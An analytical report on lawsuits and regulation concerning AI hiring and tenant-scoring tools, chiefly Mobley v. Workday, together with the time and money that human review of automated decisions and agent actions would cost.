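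Workday argued that it did not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. But its Candidate Skills Match tool rates the match between the skills in a CV and those in a job advertisement as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought that "low" could count as a denied recommendation, and left the parties to negotiate about the two middle grades.

Workday also objected that customers can switch off its AI features and that applicants' qualifications differ. Lin answered that the definition already excludes anyone the AI did not score. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, which does not depend on an applicant's qualifications, although these could affect damages later.

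Employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through Workday in the period, and the company warned that hundreds of millions of people might be invited to join the case. Lin did not accept the scale of the alleged discrimination as a reason not to notify them.

This preliminary step requires little more than a plausible claim, and Workday could ask Lin to reconsider once both sides had gathered evidence. In July 2025 she extended the collective to people scored by HiredScore, a product Workday had bought the year before, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, as Employment Law Worldview reports, and more than 15,000 did.

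### The rulings of 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can sue for indirect age discrimination, although two federal appeals courts in other regions had decided the opposite. Workday also pointed out that Congress had tried and failed to amend the law to cover applicants. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin found such arguments unconvincing because the Supreme Court had rejected similar ones.

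In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the lawyer Bussing thought the order changed little because applicants had brought such claims for years. The disagreement between courts still matters, because Workday could lose at trial and then have the age claim thrown out on appeal. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal on this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

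In March Lin dismissed the claims under California law because the complaint did not connect them to the state. The claimants amended it to say that Workday designs, maintains and controls its tools from its California headquarters, and on 22 June she let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct. Workday can therefore be liable under California law without proof that a customer broke that law. Applicants who live outside California may be able to rely on it too.

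Lin also revived a disability claim by a woman with asthma who has survived cancer. The amended complaint alleges that the tools can treat interruptions in employment and medical leave as signs of illness. The bookkeeper's complaint about her career break is similar, but in her case the gap stands in for sex rather than disability. In response to the June ruling, Workday said that the claims were false and that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes", HR Dive reports.

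A ruling on evidence may matter as much as any of these. On 29 May a second judge, Laurel Beeler, refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not lose that protection by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet. Beeler also held that Workday did not control its customers' data on applicants, so the claimants could not get it from Workday. But she ordered Workday to produce demographic records on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools in its hiring.

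### The dispute over group treatment

On 14 September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify classes for alleged discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, and that the AI can therefore reproduce existing biases. Workday disputes this. According to the claimants, people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026).

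Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. One opposes the classes (ECF 449 in the court's records), and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective (ECF 450). Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It argues that:

- The case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and each customer switches them on and configures them.
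- Recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
- For the overwhelming majority of those who opted in, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.
- The claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
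- The claimants' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because people who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections wherever they applied. It is better evidence that many claimants do not belong in the collective, since fewer than one in five of these employers had a disputed feature switched on. But most claimants applied to many employers. Someone who applied to ten, each with an 18 per cent chance of using a disputed feature, had an 86 per cent chance of applying to at least one that used it. The claimants would still have to show that the feature scored that person's application.

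Some evidence is missing because the claimants could not get it. They do not have Workday's bias tests, and they have not obtained its customers' applicant data through Workday. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages, but that analysis would also need the customers' data.

Workday's strongest argument is the one about configuration, because agency depends on what each employer delegated. The bookkeeper's employer rejects people below 75 points without opening their CVs, so it has delegated nearly the whole decision. Another customer might read every CV and use the scores only to decide which to read first. The vendor could be an agent of the first employer but not the second. The claimants can best respond that a ranking with a built-in bias disadvantages older applicants at both employers, even if to different degrees.

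Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, and few people would pay a lawyer to prove how a score affected a single application.

### Eightfold and consumer-reporting law

The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold* do not need to prove discrimination. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another vendor of hiring software, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*. The act also covers background reports that employers use in hiring. HR Dive reports that the applicants allege Eightfold collected information from unverified third-party sources without their knowledge or consent and ranked them by "likelihood of success". Eightfold has said it uses only data that candidates share or customers provide.

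If a score counts as a consumer report, the employer must get the applicant's written permission before obtaining it and give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The vendor must take reasonable steps to make the report accurate and must investigate anything she disputes. Under these rules, the bookkeeper would have seen her score of 61 points while she could still object. Damages for wilful violations are $100 to $1,000 per person, without proof of loss, so violations across one week's 10,000 applications could cost $1 million to $10 million.

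The case probably depends on whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports on them. A vendor that adds outside data to a profile fits that description better than one that only compares an employer's CVs with its vacancies. Consumer reporting law doesn't address scores that are accurate but discriminatory, so an employer could give every required notice and still reject the bookkeeper for her career break.

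### The SafeRent settlement

SafeRent, a vendor that scores tenants for landlords, has paid to settle a similar claim about housing. In 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that would have covered much of her rent. SafeRent gave her 324 points, and she needed 443. The management company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

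She and others sued, arguing that the score put Black and Hispanic renters at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and ignored the vouchers. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against the company proceed, and in November 2024 the court approved a settlement. SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and to stop giving landlords a score for applicants with vouchers for five years unless an independent body has validated it.

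The change to SafeRent's product will probably help more people than the settlement money. Because SafeRent supplied many landlords, one settlement changed what all of them see, which a claim against Louis's landlord could not have done. But a settlement sets no precedent, so it does not help Mobley prove that Workday is an agent.

### What the contract has to settle

An employer remains liable to the bookkeeper whatever its contract with the vendor says. But the employer needs information from the vendor to find a fault, explain a refusal or defend itself, and it may have no right to that information unless the contract grants it.

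Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. In 2025 Lin expected the court-order exception to give Workday access, but in 2026 Beeler held that it did not give Workday control of the data. Meanwhile, some customers had told the claimants to ask Workday for the data. A contract should therefore name the party that produces applicant data in a dispute. It should also allow routine bias tests in which the employer shares only totals for each group.

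The employer also needs to see the bias test results. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run these tests under the direction of lawyers, which keeps claimants from obtaining the results. This can also keep the results from the employer, because sharing a privileged document may end the privilege. The contract should require a separate test for ordinary business use that reports the pass rate and number of people in each group.

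**Notice of model changes.** The vendor could give 30 days' notice of any update, including a change to another company's language model inside the product. It could also run the old and new versions on the employer's 500 test applications. The employer should have the right to delay an update that widens a gap between groups.

The parties in Mobley are still arguing about whether the AI scored most of the people concerned. For each application, the log should therefore show the system's version, the score, which features were on, and whether anyone saw the result. The contract should set how long the vendor keeps these logs and require the vendor to hand them over when the contract ends.

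An employer in Colorado has 30 days to explain a refusal, and it will miss that deadline if the vendor takes a month to explain a score. Requiring the vendor to answer within five working days would leave the employer time to write the notice. The vendor should also have to rescore everyone affected when an appeal exposes a fault.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses from a claim. A promise to pay for discrimination "caused by the software" can lead to another dispute over the cause. The impact ratio depends on both the scores and the cut-off, so the vendor can blame the cut-off and the employer can blame the scores. The contract should state the settings and cut-offs for which the vendor accepts responsibility.

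American courts may not enforce a maker's promise to cover a user's liability for discrimination. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that an employer liable under Title VII has no right to make others share the cost. In 2010, a federal appeals court refused to let a property developer recover from its architect the cost of breaking disability law.

Even an enforceable indemnity may cover very little of an employer's loss. Suppose the vendor charges $60,000 a year and limits its indemnity to one year's fees. If the employer settles with 5,000 rejected women for $400 each, the vendor would pay 3 per cent of the $2 million settlement.

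## Where the safeguards slow deployment

An employer that may have to pay most of a settlement has good reason to test its system, review its decisions and keep records. It also has reason to start using the system soon, because recruiters lose time every week they work without it.

Safeguards delay deployment at three points. The first is before release, when tests, documents and audits hold up the launch, sometimes for months. But the employer does most of this work once, and it can run tests on old applications while its lawyers write the documents. Tests on small groups of applicants take longest, because collecting their data may take ten weeks.

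The second delay arises because each decision has to wait for a reviewer. It continues for as long as the system is in use and grows with the number of applications.

The third delay comes after someone finds a fault, when the employer has to suspend the system and reopen old cases. Its length depends mostly on how early the fault is found. Suppose a faulty deduction affects 400 applicants a week, and reopening a file takes six minutes. Reopening the files takes 40 hours if the fault is found after a week, but 2,080 hours if it is found after a year, when most of the vacancies are gone. Monitoring takes time, but it can shorten this delay by revealing faults earlier.

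### The time it takes to review a decision

A quick but real review might take six minutes per application. Reviewing 10,000 applications a week would then take 1,000 hours, or about 29 reviewers on a 35-hour week. Reviewing one in ten would take 100 hours, or about three reviewers.

An employer that required full review but had only five reviewers would get through 1,750 applications a week. The backlog would grow by 8,250 a week, so most applicants would never get an answer.

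The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, estimates that an hour of a manager's time costs £35, including non-wage costs. At that rate, reviewing every application costs £35,000 a week, or £1.8 million a year, which is £3.50 per application. The actual cost is probably somewhat lower, because most recruiters earn less than managers. The employer can avoid most of this cost by shortening the reviews while still describing them as reviews.

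### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna faces a lawsuit alleging that its reviews were almost instant. Its PxDx process, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether the treatment on a bill fits the patient's diagnosis. If the treatment does not fit, a Cigna doctor signs off on the refusal.

In 2023 ProPublica reported, citing company documents, that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with about 30,000 hours if each refusal had taken six minutes.

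According to the patients' complaint, as summarised in Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one medical director refused 60,000 claims in a single month. If she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Customers who appealed won about 80 per cent of the time, but as in the nH Predict case, we cannot tell from this how many of the refusals that were not appealed were wrong.

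Cigna calls ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as an industry-standard review that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments, and says the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". Checking claims against a fixed list of matching codes need not involve AI, but it is an algorithm in the ordinary sense.

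Cigna has a better argument on the substance, because if a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who read the whole file would often reach the same answer, only later. But the patients argue that the law required individual review and that Cigna misled its California customers into expecting it. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a file also can't find a second diagnosis that might justify the test.

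No court has decided who is right. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. He found that none of the patients had properly stated a claim for denied benefits but let them amend it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News reports that he dismissed three patients' claims because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their bills.

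By August 2026, two named patients remained in the suit and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) from both sides proposed that the patients ask for a class action by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The existing schedule sets the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four years after the suit began. A parallel class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

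### What the cost estimates leave out

The few official estimates of compliance costs come from bodies that were defending their own proposals. The ICO estimates that its new guidance on automated decisions will cost each organisation £111. This is the cost of one manager spending three hours and ten minutes reading 14,184 words at 75 words a minute. The ICO calls the figure a lower bound, because several teams in a large organisation will have to read the guidance. The total would be about £4.9 million for the 44,000 British businesses that it thinks use such systems.

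The ICO also lists the costs of checking suppliers, testing for fairness, keeping records and answering requests, but does not estimate them. It attributes these costs mostly to the legislation, and its assessment covers only what the guidance adds. It expects the benefits to outweigh the costs. One benefit it lists is a saving of £4.7 million a year on legal advice, although a footnote attributes that saving to the legislation too.

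The main EU cost estimates come from the European Commission, which proposed the AI Act and later proposed delaying parts of it. In 2021 it estimated that a company providing a high-risk system would pay at most about €10,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. In a staff paper supporting the delay, it acknowledged that no reliable calculations existed because most of the Act did not yet apply. It still estimated that starting the high-risk duties without technical standards would raise costs by 34 per cent, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU.

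The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early. The survey drew 44 responses. Of those who answered this question, 20 per cent expected costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13.3 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.7 per cent expected 20 to 50. The rest gave no figure. The Commission's average results if one counts the first group as 80, uses the midpoints for the next two, and counts everyone else as zero:

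0.2 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 ≈ 34

Leaving out the people who gave no figure would raise the average to 57 per cent. All the percentages are also multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that only 15 or 30 companies answered. The estimate could easily be far too high or too low.

Companies describe a heavier burden. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without adding real value to its product. A small legal technology firm complained of about 1,000 pages of rules, which would take 89 hours to read once at the ICO's reading speed, assuming 400 words a page. KIBV lobbies for lighter rules and offers no data to support its claim that these cases are representative. But small firms do have fewer people than large ones to read the same rules.

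None of these figures includes the 29 reviewers, who would probably cost the employer more than everything else combined.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

Unclear rules can slow companies down as much as strict ones. The technical standards for high-risk systems were meant to specify how providers could meet the AI Act's general requirements. Following the standards is voluntary, but a provider that does so is presumed to comply and can sometimes assess its own system instead of paying an outside body. The standards were late, and many governments missed their August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act.

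Without the standards, a vendor could have tested and documented its ranking system for August 2026 based on its own reading of the Act, but it might then have had to redo much of the work when the standards appeared. Small vendors without lawyers would have found this hardest.

The Commission also had a broader economic aim. In November 2025 it presented the delay as part of a package that could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 (European Commission, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow*, 2025). In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Niestadt (2026) connects the package with Draghi's argument, in his report on European competitiveness, that excessive regulation puts EU companies at a disadvantage. Of the €429.5 million a year that the AI amendments might save, however, the largest part, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies'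 duty to make sure their staff understand AI, not from the delay.

Consumer groups and some standards bodies replied that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Critics also objected that the Commission had carried out no separate impact assessment, a decision it justified by saying the changes were technical.

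The Commission wanted the duties to start once the standards were ready, or on a final date if they were not ready by then. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) records that Denmark and Ireland preferred fixed dates. So did CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google. Fixed dates prevailed, and the Parliament's committees backed the amended proposal by 101 votes to 9. The committees and the Council also wanted to keep a simplified register of systems that providers had classified as not high-risk, which the Commission had proposed to abolish.

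The European Union published the final regulation on 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties were due to start. It gave companies that had waited another 16 months to prepare, after those that had prepared on time had already spent the money.

The missing standards are a good reason to give providers more time, but a weaker reason to give deployers more time. An employer does not need a technical standard to assign competent reviewers or keep its logs for six months. Because of the delay, systems first sold during the extra 16 months may also never have to comply.

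### How Colorado dropped its duty of care

Colorado repealed its duties on companies using AI before they took effect. The 2024 act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI, and deployers to run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their systems. Technology firms, investors and business groups objected from the start. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with stated reservations, and the legislature then delayed it. In August 2025 lawmakers announced a deal to rewrite the act, but lobbyists defeated it within half a day, according to the Miami Herald's *After two years of struggle, lawmakers are poised to rewrite* (2026).

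Polis then convened a task force of business, consumer and other groups. Its meetings were not fully public, and it published a draft in March 2026. Lawmakers introduced nearly the same text on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, with few votes against.

The case against the old act was mainly economic. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, says in CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* that it had a "chilling effect" and had already driven some technology businesses away. Start-ups and their investors particularly disliked the impact assessments. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democrat who sponsored both acts, agreed that the assessments would have been harder for start-ups than for large AI firms. He tried to restore them, with some legal protection for companies that completed them, but gave up because the compromise might have collapsed.

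Rodriguez also blamed lobbying. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he joked that the money spent on the issue could have paid for a new wing at the Capitol.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 act. According to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026), xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression and that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. Two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case. It argued that the act's duty to prevent unintended differences between groups and its exemption for algorithms designed to increase diversity both violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also said that removing such barriers was necessary for America to succeed in "the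 AI race". The state agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and the legislature replaced it before any court ruled on these arguments.

The lawsuit probably mattered less than its timing suggests, because the task force had published its draft before xAI sued. But federal pressure had begun earlier, with a 2025 executive order in which President Trump criticised Colorado's act by name. The constitutional objections also apply more to the duty of care than to the impact assessments, because a company can assess how its system affects different groups without having to equalise the results. Opposition from start-ups and investors better explains why the assessments were dropped.

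EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) says the amended law no longer includes the duty of care, risk programmes, impact assessments or reports to the attorney general. It also criticises the law for its many exemptions and for not letting people sue companies that violate their new rights. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told the Miami Herald that assessments can prevent bias before it harms anyone, and "might be burdensome, but that doesn't mean they're not good". Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology said the new act shifts more of the work to the individual, but called it a starting point.

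Some consumer advocates defended the compromise. Adam Fox of the Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, who sat on the task force, said all sides had made concessions. The Gazette (2026) reported that a coalition of labour and civic groups was "cautiously optimistic". Jim Samuel, a professor at Rutgers University, argued that nobody can remove all bias from data, so the best protection is to tell people how a decision was made. That is a good argument for notices, but notices help only people who act on them, and most people never appeal. The 2024 act never took effect, so nobody can say how much discrimination it would have prevented or how many businesses it would have driven away.

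The dispute is now over the new act's detailed rules. In October 2026 Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and pointed out that the state had published no cost estimate. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objects that this promise is not binding. The request for more time is reasonable, since the final rules may appear only days before the act takes effect on 1 January. Under its agreement with the state, xAI can also renew its request to block the law within 28 days of the final rules.

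### Agents that take many small steps

Human review is harder to organise for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own, than for software that only produces a score. In recruitment, an agent might open a CV, look up a former employer, draft an email and book an interview. If it takes 12 steps per application, 10,000 applications a week would produce 120,000 steps. Approving each step in ten seconds, which is too little time to read a CV, would take 333 hours a week, the work of nearly ten full-time reviewers.

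People who are asked to approve many actions approve nearly all of them. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

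Watching an agent work probably helps programmers more than it would help recruiters, because a programmer often finds out within minutes that the code does not run, while a recruiter may never learn that the agent passed over a good bookkeeper.

A reviewer who approves steps one by one can also miss the decision they produce together. Suppose an agent sorts applicants by the date of their last job, then offers interview slots in that order until none are left. Each step looks harmless, but together they deny the bookkeeper an interview because of her career break, without anyone having approved a refusal.

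The employer can instead require approval only for actions with serious effects. The agent could read and summarise freely, but would need a person's permission to reject someone, delete a file or fill the last interview slot. This removes the pointless requests, cutting the total from 120,000 to about 9,500 rejections. Reviewing those at six minutes each would still take 950 hours, so the employer would need nearly as many reviewers as before.

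### Designs that cost little time

An employer can start by using the system on 5 per cent of its applications, or 500 a week, and have people review all 500. The review takes 50 hours a week, which is less than two reviewers' working time. If a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks, it affects at most 1,000 people instead of 20,000. The employer can give the system more applications after each successful check.

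Once the system handles all applications, three reviewers can read a random tenth of them before the week's refusals go out. Holding the refusals until the reviewers finish requires no extra staff, and applicants are unlikely to mind the delay much.

An employer can decide faster when the decision is easy to reverse. For example, it could mark a bookkeeper's application "on hold" while interviews are still open, so that a reviewer who finds a fault in the decision can put her back on the list. This does not work for an urgent operation, or for a job that someone else has already started.

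An automatic pause stops the system from sending refusals when an alarm goes off. The pause needs a fallback, because a week's pause with only five reviewers leaves 8,250 applications unread, or 825 hours of work. A narrower pause is usually better. If the alarm concerns one deduction that affects 400 applicants, the system can hold those 400 applications and keep processing the rest, which leaves reviewers 40 hours of work.

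### Conflicts that remain

A cautious release protects most people but can delay bias testing for small minorities. With 500 applications a week, the employer can detect a gap between pass rates of 50 per cent for men and 40 per cent for women within about two weeks. If an ethnic minority submits 2 per cent of applications, or ten a week, detecting the same gap takes about 19 weeks. Expanding faster would produce the evidence sooner but expose more people to a possibly biased system. Amsterdam faced this dilemma when it stopped its pilot.

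Sampling does not help the bookkeeper if her CV has a rare problem and is not in the sample. Only a review of every file would give her a real chance of having the problem caught, and that would again require the 29 reviewers.

The employer also pays for the review, although the applicant usually loses more without one. If 8 per cent of refusals are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, reviewing 100 refusals costs £350 and finds about five suitable people, at £73 each. An employer that is short of bookkeepers might gladly pay that, but one that already has 500 good candidates to interview has no commercial reason to.
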